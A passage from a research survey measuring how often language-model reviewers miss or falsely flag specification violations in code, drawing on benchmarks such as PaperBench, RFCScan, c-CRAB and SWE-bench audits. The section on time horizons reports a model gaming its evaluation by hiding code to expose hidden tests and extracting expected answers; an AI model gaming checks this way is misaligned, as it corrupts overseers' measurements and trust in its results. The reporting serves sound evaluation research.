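| Project | Correct links found by similarity search | Correct links found by GPT-5 reading everything | Files GPT-5 returned per requirement |
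|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | 80.5% | 87.3% | 20 |
| iTrust (health care) | 53.1% | 85.7% | 16 |
| Dronology (drones) | 44.8% | 69.7% | 26 |
| Average | 59.5% | 80.9% | |

Similarity search fails when the code uses different words from the requirement. Under one eTour requirement, when a tourist leaves feedback on a site, the program must check that the tourist hasn't already done so, validate and store the text, and add the site to the tourist's list of visited sites. Six files implement this, but the search-based method found only the two whose vocabulary resembles the requirement's. It missed the other four, including `ControlData`, so the reviewer would not be shown a mistake in that file.

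Only 17.8% of the links that GPT-5 returned between requirements and files were correct, which Banerjee and colleagues treat as a tradeoff for finding more of the correct links. This is less serious for an audit than it sounds, because a wrong file only gives the reviewer more to read, while a missing one can hide a violation for good. The amount of reading is also similar to that of a simpler method. GPT-5 returned 4,759 links over the three projects, slightly fewer than the 4,920 produced by taking 20 files for every requirement.

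The instructions mattered as much as the access. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5 read the same projects in full and found only 50.4% of the correct links. When one copy of GPT-5 argued for each link, a second argued against it and a third decided, they found 71.0% of the correct links, and 24.5% of their answers were correct. A person checking links by hand might prefer this version, but an auditor who passes the files to another model would do better with the longer list.

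These percentages can't simply replace the 90% in the illustration, because they are shares of files, not of requirements. A reviewer that sees two of six files may still notice the violation. In an unfavourable case, where the violation shows in only one linked file and is equally likely to be in any of them, the overall share found would fall from 73% to 48% with similarity search, and to 65% with GPT-5 reading everything.

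Other tracing results are similar. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports that its method finds about 60 to 70% of correct links and calls this too low for use without human oversight. In *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* (2025), which used five small games, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 correctly judged whether a requirement traced to the code about 95% of the time. When they had to identify the lines, GPT-4o found 79% of the right ones and Llama 68%. A verdict can therefore be right even when the evidence quoted for it is incomplete.

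Tracing studies leave out violations where the programmer forgot a requirement altogether, because a list of correct links has no entry for code that doesn't exist. These violations are common, since about half of the 47 faults that RFCScan found are missing checks or missing behaviour. When a reviewer finds no code for a requirement, it has to decide whether the code is absent or the search failed. A reviewer that reports "not found" should list the places it searched, so that a person can repeat the search.

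### Judging one requirement at a time

OpenAI's *PaperBench* offers the most direct comparison of reviewers with human experts on long lists of requirements. It asks AI agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) worked with an author of each paper to break it down into requirements that a person could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 papers yielded 8,316 requirements, about 416 per paper. A requirement might be that the code loads a particular dataset and scores a model on it, or that the results show a particular trend.

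To test reviewers, Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, from partial reproductions of five papers. People graded every requirement as met or unmet to provide the reference labels. The reviewer gets the paper, the full list of requirements and the one to judge. Because the code is often too long for one prompt, the reviewer first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. For some requirements, it also gets the output of running the code.

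| Reviewer | Verdicts that match the human grade | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 81% | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately in their main results. For o3-mini, precision and recall were also 83%, which suggests the two kinds of error were about equally common. If about half the requirements were met, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate would both be near 17%.

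That is a good result for models from January 2025 or earlier, but it covers only part of an audit. People had already turned each paper into requirements, which took several weeks per paper, so the 17% excludes losses from that first step. It includes losses from the second step, finding the code, because choosing the wrong ten files can lead to a wrong verdict. In the illustration, finding the code and judging it both succeed in $0.90 \times 0.85$, or about 77%, of cases, slightly worse than o3-mini did. Starace and colleagues call their reviewer less accurate than an expert, and they leave submissions designed to fool it to future work.

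#### Whether the verdict depends on the requirement

A reviewer might judge the general quality of the code and pay little attention to the particular requirement. One way to test this is to reverse only the requirement, which should also reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied this test to 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with written grading criteria. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

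These are verdicts on health advice, and reviewers may do better with code. Also, a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand, though not necessarily all of them, so some may not be true opposites. Even so, the test takes so little work that any audit could include it. An auditor could give a reviewer of the February function the rule that February has 28 days in years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and then a version that says 29. If the reviewer passes the same program both times, at least one verdict is wrong, and the auditor can tell this without reference labels.

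How the task is worded also affects false alarms. When Kamba and colleagues told an early version of SPECA to look for bugs, 88% of its alarms were false. They then had the model try to prove that the program met a requirement and report a fault only where the proof failed. They think this reduced speculation because the model had to state a specific claim first.

Results from running a program can help reviewers find defects they would miss by reading the code alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had models look for defects in the tasks and scoring programs of AI benchmarks. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 16.7% of the defects when it had only the task materials, and 8.3% when it also had an agent's program and the log of its evaluation. On a second benchmark, the extra material helped some models but not others.

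### Whole audits and what they missed

Zheng and colleagues ran RFCScan, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on implementations of six protocols. The RFCs were 19 to 54 pages long, and the programs were 5,200 to 17,300 lines. RFCScan raised 83 alarms, of which the researchers judged 68 correct. Those 68 alarms pointed to 47 distinct faults, 40 of them previously unknown to the projects. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed or fixed 20 and rejected none of those they had responded to.

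The paper's "false positive rate" of 18.1% is 1 minus precision, meaning the share of the system's reports that were wrong, not the share of correct cases it flagged. The paper gives no miss rate. Zheng and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time and tried GitHub's Copilot assistant on the same RFC sections.

| Version | Alarms that were correct | Distinct faults found |
|---|---|---|
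| Full RFCScan | 82% | 47 |
| Without summaries of the code | 51% | 26 |
| Without fetching related functions | 45% | 35 |
| Without a second look at alarms | 36% | 44 |
| Copilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% | 37 |

Removing the summaries, which guide the search for relevant code, caused the largest drop in faults found. The second look mainly removed false alarms. Copilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found fewer faults than RFCScan despite using a newer model, so the way RFCScan organised the audit made up for its weaker model.

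In the same experiments, the system without the second look found 13 real faults in the program for Babel, a routing protocol, where the full version found 10. It also found one more than the full version in the BFD program. Without fetching related functions, the system found two already reported faults in the program for a third protocol, NHRP, where the full version found only new ones. The full version therefore missed at least six real faults, or 11% of the 53 that these counts establish, and its true miss rate could be far higher.

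We also don't know how many faults remained after NIO's audit. The audit raised eight alarms or open questions about the mature WiFi code, and Zhou and colleagues found no false alarms among those they inspected. One led to a fix for a high-priority fault.

#### Scientific papers and their code

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected a larger set of known defects, in which a scientific paper describes one method and its published code does another. For example, the code may scale the data differently from how the paper specifies. They found 92 real cases in complaints on GitHub and in papers by people who had tried to reproduce the work, and had GPT-5 plant another 543. The typical paper has about 14,000 tokens (roughly 10,000 words) and its code about 39,000.

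Each of 22 models received a paper and its code in one prompt and had to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the 92 real cases. The sampling uncertainty is about 10 percentage points either way, so this figure is more precise than SPECA's 47%, though it is for a different task.

Some of the cases would not count as violations in an ordinary audit. In a "paper omission", the code contains an important component that the paper doesn't mention, but a program with an extra component may still meet its specification. The models did particularly badly on these cases, so their miss rate for plain contradictions is probably lower than 53%. False alarms are hard to count here, as in other test sets built from known defects, although Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe the best models as precise.

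Gemini 3.1 Pro had also helped prepare the reference labels. It and GPT-5 received a description of each suspected discrepancy and checked whether it was there, and people decided the cases where the two models disagreed. Gemini could therefore help confirm discrepancies described to it, but it found fewer than half when it had to look for them itself. This supports asking a reviewer about one requirement at a time instead of asking for a list of everything wrong.

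Labels prepared this way may make reviewers look better than they are, because a discrepancy that both models failed to recognise would have been left out of the set. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar bias in a test of how well models find outdated statements in a project's documentation. An earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47 real errors on the test's answer key, so the key favours errors that models can find.

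| Study | Document | Reviewer | How the faults became known | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | Research papers, about 416 requirements each | o3-mini | People graded every requirement | About 17%, with the list supplied | About 17% |
| Kamba and colleagues, automatic list | Ethereum specification | Claude Opus and Sonnet 4.5 | Contest judges | 47% (7 of 15) | Not reported |
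| Kamba and colleagues, with expert additions | Ethereum specification | Claude Opus and Sonnet 4.5 | Contest judges | 0 of 15 | 33% of alarms, at least 4% of checks |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | Research papers, about 10,000 words | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 Mini | Complaints and reproduction attempts | 53% | Unknown |
| Zheng and colleagues | RFCs, 19–54 pages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The system's own alarms | At least 11% | 18% of alarms |
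| Zhou and colleagues | Vehicle requirements, 222 items | Claude Opus 4.6 | The system's own alarms | Unknown | None among those inspected |

Miss rates were low in the two cases where people had supplied the requirements or filled the gaps in the list. When the models had to work out what to check, they missed about half of the known faults. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the human input made the difference, but the pattern agrees with what Kamba and colleagues saw when they changed only the list.

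### The effect of specification length

No published experiment appears to have lengthened a specification while leaving the program and its faults unchanged. The evidence is indirect and doesn't all concern the same thing.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych report that models were worse at detecting discrepancies in long inputs. Their inputs combine the paper with the code, and the code is usually longer, so the effect may have little to do with the specification. It may also arise because papers with large codebases describe more complicated methods. RFCScan found 34 faults in the three programs whose RFCs have 49 pages or more and 13 in the three with shorter RFCs. Longer standards contain more rules to break, so RFCScan could find more faults in those programs even if it missed a larger share of them.

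*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) examined the effect of specification length, but for models writing code with a mathematical proof of correctness rather than reviewing it. The length of the formal specification was the weakest of three predictors of success, and the length of the model's own solution predicted failure better. A very short specification can describe a very hard problem. This is also true in an audit, where one sentence may govern code in dozens of files.

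How much a specification's length matters probably depends on how the reviewer receives the text. If one prompt contains everything, each added requirement competes with the rest for the model's attention. If the reviewer checks one requirement at a time, the others needn't affect its judgement, but the amount of text it has to process grows quickly. PaperBench's reviewer rereads the paper and the full list of requirements for every requirement it checks, and uses about 50 million tokens per submission.

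Splitting the text also separates related rules. A term may be defined 30 pages before the rule that uses it, and an exception may be in another document. Several of the requirements that SPECA failed to derive depended on such connections. Longer specifications have more of them, so length may reduce reliability mostly in the first step, when the reviewer derives requirements and has not yet read any code.

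Researchers could separate these effects by planting a violation of one requirement in a program and giving the reviewer that requirement alone, then among 10, 100 and 1,000 others that the program meets. They would test the reviewer with all the requirements in a single prompt and with a separate prompt for each. If misses increased only in the single prompt, auditors could avoid the problem by splitting the document. A third version would give the reviewer the original prose and let it extract the requirements itself. If misses increased mainly there, a model that judges code better would not help much, and the money would be better spent on people to check the extracted requirements.

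## Reviewers tested on real pull requests and repositories

Programmers who share a project usually propose changes to its main copy through a *pull request*, which bundles the changed lines with a title and a description of their purpose. Other people comment, the author revises the change, and a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main copy. Public projects keep these records for years, so researchers can give a language-model reviewer a change that people once reviewed and compare its findings with theirs.

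Pull requests and repositories contain real code and real mistakes, but nobody has a complete list of the defects. A reviewer's comment that matches no known defect may be a false alarm, or it may identify a real defect that nobody had found.

### Problems that human reviewers raised

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human review comments into tests. They call the result c-CRAB. In one pull request to a library for chat bots, a human reviewer noticed that a new function would crash on the input `[1]` instead of rejecting it. In simplified form, the test for that comment is:

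```python
def test_check_keyboard():
    assert check_keyboard_type([1]) is False
```

The reviewer being evaluated never sees the test. It reads the pull request and writes comments, which a separate coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) then follows to revise the code. If the revised code passes the test, the reviewer gets credit for finding the problem.

Zhang and colleagues began with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests. GPT-5.2 discarded comments that made no checkable complaint, such as questions and praise, and wrote tests for the rest. Each test had to fail on the original code and pass on the code after people corrected it. Finally, the coding agent had to pass the test when it followed the human comment. This step removed more than half of the remaining comments and left 234, on 184 pull requests.

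| Reviewer | Comments written | Passed, 42 tests that run the code | Passed, 192 tests that inspect the code | Passed, all 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

The four reviewers together passed 41.5% of the tests. Many of the human comments concern documentation, design or ease of maintenance, where the reviewers did worst, so the remaining 58% is not a miss rate for violations of a specification. The reviewers did better on functional correctness and unusual inputs, which matter more to an audit. On the 42 tests that run the code, three of the reviewers passed 16 each, although Claude Code had written four times as many comments as Codex.

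The tests that inspect the code can also require one particular fix. In a pull request to PostHog, an analytics product, a new database field held a list of names of up to 200 characters each. The human reviewer asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code warned that the limit could cause failures and suggested raising it to 400, the limit on a similar field. The test failed because it checks for the unlimited type by name. The human reviewer's reason seems to have been mistaken, since the worry was that three 60-character names would not fit, but Django applies the limit to each name separately.

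Zhang and colleagues list human reviewers at 100% because they kept only comments that led the coding agent to pass. A second human reading the same pull requests would probably have raised only some of the same problems. The study also has no control run in which the agent revises the code without comments, so some of the passes may have had nothing to do with the reviewer.

c-CRAB doesn't penalize a reviewer for comments that match no human comment. To check whether such comments were worth reading, two people examined 92 comments on six of the pull requests and judged 84% useful. Most of the unmatched comments were therefore probably legitimate, at least by the loose standard of pointing out a valid issue or an improvement.

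### Faults that human reviewers missed

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, by contrast, collected bugs that had got past whatever human review their pull requests received. They took bugs from SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified, and used each project's history to find the pull request that had introduced each one. They dropped a bug if its lines came from more than one pull request, or if a language model judged that careful review could not have caught it. They then checked one part of the collection by hand, which left 174 bugs.

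The reviewers saw the changed lines and the description. In one condition they made a single pass. In the other, which used the Reflexion method, they also reread the change and their own comments, with instructions to look for bugs they had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each comment as a description of the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise.

| Reviewer | Method | Miss rate | Comments judged to be noise | Useful comments per noise comment |
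|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single pass | 73% | 16% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Pressed for missed bugs | 67% | 34% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini | Single pass | 82% | 26% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | Pressed for missed bugs | 72% | 52% | 0.91 |

Pressing GPT-5.2 raised the number of known bugs it found from 47 to 57 out of 174. The published percentages imply that it also raised the number of noise comments from about 216 to about 379, or roughly 16 more for each extra bug. For GPT-5-mini, the increase was about 35 noise comments per extra bug. GPT-5.2's gain of ten bugs could be due to chance, but its increase in noise is too large for that.

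Pressing GPT-5.2 is worthwhile under Trębacz and colleagues' expected-value rule only if finding one more bug justifies the time spent on 16 bad comments. Pereira and colleagues recommend the pressed version for security-critical audits.

The paper also reports precision of only 3 to 5%, mostly because of how it is scored. Each pull request has one known bug, and GPT-5.2 wrote between seven and eight comments on each in a single pass. Even if it had found every bug, its precision would have been about 13%, because the formula counts all other valid suggestions as errors. The noise share is a better guide, though it relies on another model to classify comments as noise.

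c-CRAB and CR-Bench give similar miss rates, mostly between two thirds and four fifths, from nearly opposite sets of defects. Bugs that escaped human review should be harder than average, and problems that a human raised should be easier. But c-CRAB also asks for matters of taste that a reviewer has little reason to mention, which may explain why its scores are no better.

### Reviews limited to the changed lines

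A pull request shows what changed, and a defect may lie in how the change affects code elsewhere. Suppose a programmer adds two lines to the February function so that it no longer gives an answer for impossible years:

```diff
 def february_days(year):
+    if year < 1:
+        return None
```

The change can break a file that the pull request doesn't touch, even though it looks sensible. If that file computes the first of March as `31 + february_days(year) + 1`, it now crashes on years it used to accept, because Python can't add `None` to a number. A reviewer that reads only the changed lines can't detect this.

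*OpenCodeReview* (2026), which describes an open-source review tool from Alibaba, argues that this limit leaves reviewers largely unable to detect broken callers, faults spread over several files and violations of project-wide conventions. It supports this claim with citations rather than its own experiment. Trębacz and colleagues provide better evidence, since they measured an improvement in a reviewer's results when it had access to the repository and could run code. Pereira and colleagues also suspect that missing context explains some of their reviewers' failures.

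An agent given the whole repository chooses which files to open and which searches to run. It may choose differently next time, so the same pull request can get a different review. *OpenCodeReview* reduces this freedom. Fixed rules decide which files to review and what to check in each, one agent reviews each file with six tools, and a final step deletes comments that the changed lines contradict. The paper measures the quality and cost of the reviews but not how well they agree from run to run, so we don't know how much steadier this design makes them.

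Fixed rules can also make a reviewer miss problems. By default, the tool skips test fixtures (the prepared data that tests run on), generated code, and any file whose changes would fill more than 80% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). These defaults are reasonable for everyday work, but in an audit they could hide tampered test data or the largest change in the submission. An auditor therefore needs a list of the files the tool skipped.

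Repeated reviews can make use of the instability. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, had a model combine several reviews of the same pull request and discard the points it thought wrong. This raised F1 by up to 44%, a gain that would be hard to explain if every review had contained the same findings. The discarding matters. Suppose a reviewer reports a certain real defect in half of its runs and a certain false alarm in a fifth of them. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing each at least once in three runs is

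$$1 - 0.5^3 \approx 0.88 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$$

so a simple pooling of the comments would find more defects and also collect many more false alarms.

### When tests and maintainers disagree

Several studies described earlier take reference labels from the tests in SWE-bench Verified or similar collections. Those tests can pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

METR (2026) tested whether maintainers would merge AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of its tasks, without being told which pull requests came from AI. The agents ran on models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

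The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raised it by almost half. If we treat the merged fixes as correct, the maintainers had a false-alarm rate of 32%. Many of the fixes they rejected were close to acceptance, since they rated about 85% of the human fixes at least 80% of the way there.

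A maintainer may refuse a change even if it meets its specification. The maintainers refused changes mainly because they failed to solve the problem, broke other code or were badly written. Only the first two reasons would normally concern an audit, and refusals of the newer Claude models' changes shifted towards the third. The agents also had one attempt each, while a human author would have answered the comments and tried again. The share of test-passing programs that violate their requirements is therefore above zero but well below half.

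The opposite error is the subject of the OpenAI audit mentioned earlier, published as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The 59.4% with serious flaws come to 82 tasks:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution. One task asks a diagram tool for Python code to show the types of variables. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so a program that solves the problem under any other name fails.
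- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the task didn't request. One came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The task describes one of them and the tests check all three.
- The other seven had various other problems.

Even if the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would be 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI explained in its later audit that the flaws arose because people wrote these tests to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

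METR found much less of this. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted flawed tests, while METR counted valid changes that the tests had rejected, and a flawed test can still fail an invalid change. METR's sample was also small and not random, and one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 16%.

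#### What this does to a reviewer's score

Suppose a perfect reviewer is scored against test results on 200 programs. Of the 100 that pass the tests, 20 violate the specification in ways the tests don't cover. Of the 100 that fail, 10 comply with the specification but fail because of a bad test.

| | Perfect reviewer rejects | Perfect reviewer passes | Recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 programs that pass the tests | 20 | 80 | False-alarm rate 20% |
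| 100 programs that fail the tests | 90 | 10 | Miss rate 10% |

Both error rates are measured entirely against the labels, so a worse reviewer that missed the same bugs as the tests could score better. This reliance on the labels is also why Shen and colleagues' results on Django repairs changed so much when they excluded the doubtful cases.

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had a language model judge whether pull requests contained evidence that someone had checked the change. They compared its answers on 25 pull requests with labels from two human raters. The model agreed with the final labels in 4 to 60% of cases, depending on the question, against a target of 80%. But the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.154, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. With labels this unreliable, one can't tell how much of the model's disagreement with them came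 from its own errors.

The same study suggests that how well a pull request is documented influences a model's verdict. The model judged that AI-written pull requests showed more evidence of checking than human-written ones. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for size, links to a reported issue and the presence of test files, the differences shrank by 34 to 60%. For the one question decided by a fixed rule that did not use the description, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from zero.

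#### Public code the reviewer may remember

OpenAI's audit gives another reason to doubt evidence from public repositories. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their human-written fixes, which they must have seen in training. On one Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from the release notes, and the tests required it even though the task did not.

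OpenAI was concerned with models that write code, but a memorized fix could also help a reviewer, because it shows what was wrong with the original code. c-CRAB and CR-Bench both draw on public projects, so reviewers may miss more problems than these benchmarks report when the code is private and wasn't in the model's training data. Neither study tested for this effect.

### A score that depends on catching the cheats

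Missed test gaming can distort more than a reviewer's own record. METR measures coding agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Successes and failures on tasks of many lengths determine a curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the results. The curve crosses 50% at $t = e^{a/b}$. Small changes in how quickly success declines with length therefore have large effects. With $t$ in hours, $a = 2.4$ and $b = 1$, the horizon is 11 hours. If $b$ falls to 0.5, it is about 120 hours.

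METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
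|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three are based on the same attempts. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating is not neutral, because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which have the most influence on the far end of the curve. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

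All three rules count any cheating that METR missed as an honest success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high. It could also be too low if METR wrongly labelled honest attempts as cheating. METR gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for its detection, so nobody can correct the estimate for either error.

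## What measured error rates imply for a whole audit

Readers can learn little about an audit from a miss rate unless they also know how many requirements there are and how many the program violates. This section uses an invented audit of 400 requirements as its example throughout, of which the program violates 20 and meets 380.

### Three reviewers on the same 400 requirements

A lenient reviewer might miss half of the violations and wrongly reject 5% of the compliant requirements, which is close to how GPT-5.4 performed on transcripts without the agents' reasoning. A strict reviewer might miss 2.4% of the violations and wrongly reject 26% of the compliant requirements, as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Jin and Chen tested them on short functions.

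The third reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5, is more accurate than the first two, and its error rates were measured on hardware designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification and a circuit description written in Verilog, and asked whether the circuit complied. Each of the 114 designs had a correct and a faulty version. Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faulty versions and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones.

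| Reviewer | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (50% misses, 5% false alarms) | 10 | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| Strict (2.4% misses, 26% false alarms) | 19.5 | 0.5 | 99 | 16% |
| Accurate (3.5% misses, 1.8% false alarms) | 19.3 | 0.7 | 7 | 74% |

These are averages over many such audits. They also apply rates for whole programs or transcripts to single requirements, which is a simplification.

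The lenient reviewer passes 371 requirements, of which 10 (2.7%) are violated. Before the review, 5% of requirements were violated, so the reviewer's approval only roughly halves the risk that a requirement is violated.

The strict reviewer has the worst precision but may be the better choice where a missed violation could hurt someone. If a person needs 15 minutes to check an alarm, the reviewer's roughly 118 alarms take about 30 hours. Checking all 400 requirements by hand would take 100 hours. The strict reviewer therefore saves about 70 hours and misses about one violation every two audits. But its low miss rate was measured on short functions and probably wouldn't hold in a large program. People who have just dismissed dozens of false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

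Miss rates alone would not have distinguished most of the models in Mahmud's experiment. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 5.5 had the same miss rate, but in this audit GPT-5.4 would raise 110 false alarms and Haiku 5.5 would raise 7.

#### The chance of finding every violation

If a reviewer misses each violation with probability $m$, and the misses are independent of each other, it finds all 20 with probability $(1-m)^{20}$.

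| Miss rate | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million |
| 12% | 8% |
| 3.5% | 49% |
| 2.4% | 62% |
| 0.26% | 95% |

A reviewer with a 12% miss rate, which is typical for the gamed single-file programs in ImpossibleBench, would almost always miss at least one of 20 violations. Haiku's 3.5% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on four misses in 114 designs. The true rate could be about 8%, which would make the chance of finding all 20 violations 19%.

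Misses may come in groups, since misunderstanding one term can affect several requirements. Suppose the 20 violations form four groups of five, and the reviewer finds or misses each group as a whole. With a 12% miss rate, the chance of finding every violation rises to 60%, but a reviewer that misses any will miss at least five. The average number missed is 2.4 whether or not the misses are grouped.

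### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two lenient reviewers check the same requirements, and a person looks at anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss a given violation with probability $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25%. The pair then misses 5 violations instead of 10, and raises 37 false alarms instead of 19. If they always err on the same requirements, the second reviewer changes nothing. In between, the chance that both miss is

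$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

The most recent measurements come from models that judge text. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was 0.21 for ten judges built from five small open-weight models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that decided whether one sentence follows from another.

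Both papers convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between pairs. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones, Kohli's nine are worth 2.2, and the three leading models are worth 1.4. This number describes how much statistical evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

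*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides evidence closer to code review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. Those counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses. One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude and the 64% expected if the models' misses were independent. The comparison is fragile because Song could not verify the records of the Claude reviews, and software matched the comments to the errors without a human check. One review by each model was also not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

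Here is what these correlations would do to the pair of lenient reviewers, if the same correlation applied to misses and to false alarms:

| Correlation | Measured in | Violations both miss | False alarms from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (independent) | 5 | 37 |
| 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues, small models | 6 | 33 |
| 0.31 | Song | 7 | 31 |
| 0.39 | Kohli | 7 | 30 |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 8 | 27 |
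| 1 | (identical) | 10 | 19 |

Correlation between reviewers' errors increases the rate of shared misses by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. If two reviewers each miss 12% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss a given violation only 1.4% of the time, and the chance of finding all 20 violations rises from 8% with one reviewer to 75% with two. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both miss a given violation 7.4% of the time, and the chance of finding all 20 rises only to 22%.

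#### Why reviewers share errors

Using a second reviewer from another company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07, but the small models chose correctly 66% of the time, so as second reviewers they would probably add many false alarms.

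Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found a similar pattern in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A reviewer may likewise share mistakes with the model that wrote the code.

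Some shared errors come from the specification. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 programs for one missile-launch specification and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Human programmers had shown the same tendency in a 1986 experiment with this specification. If reviewers have trouble with the same passages, clarifying the text may help more than adding another model. Redundancy was still useful, as a majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

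Wrong reference labels can make the correlation between judges' errors look higher than it is, because every judge that answers a mislabeled item correctly is counted as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among the small models barely changed. But the leading models disagree with only 7 to 9% of the labels, so a few bad labels could account for much more of the apparent overlap in their errors.

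#### Repeated reviews and majority votes

Asking the same model again for a yes-or-no verdict adds little. Mahmud asked three models five times each, and each model gave the same answer all five times on 93 to 94% of the circuits. Taking a majority vote never improved accuracy. Open-ended reviews, such as those in SWR-Bench, seem to vary more from run to run.

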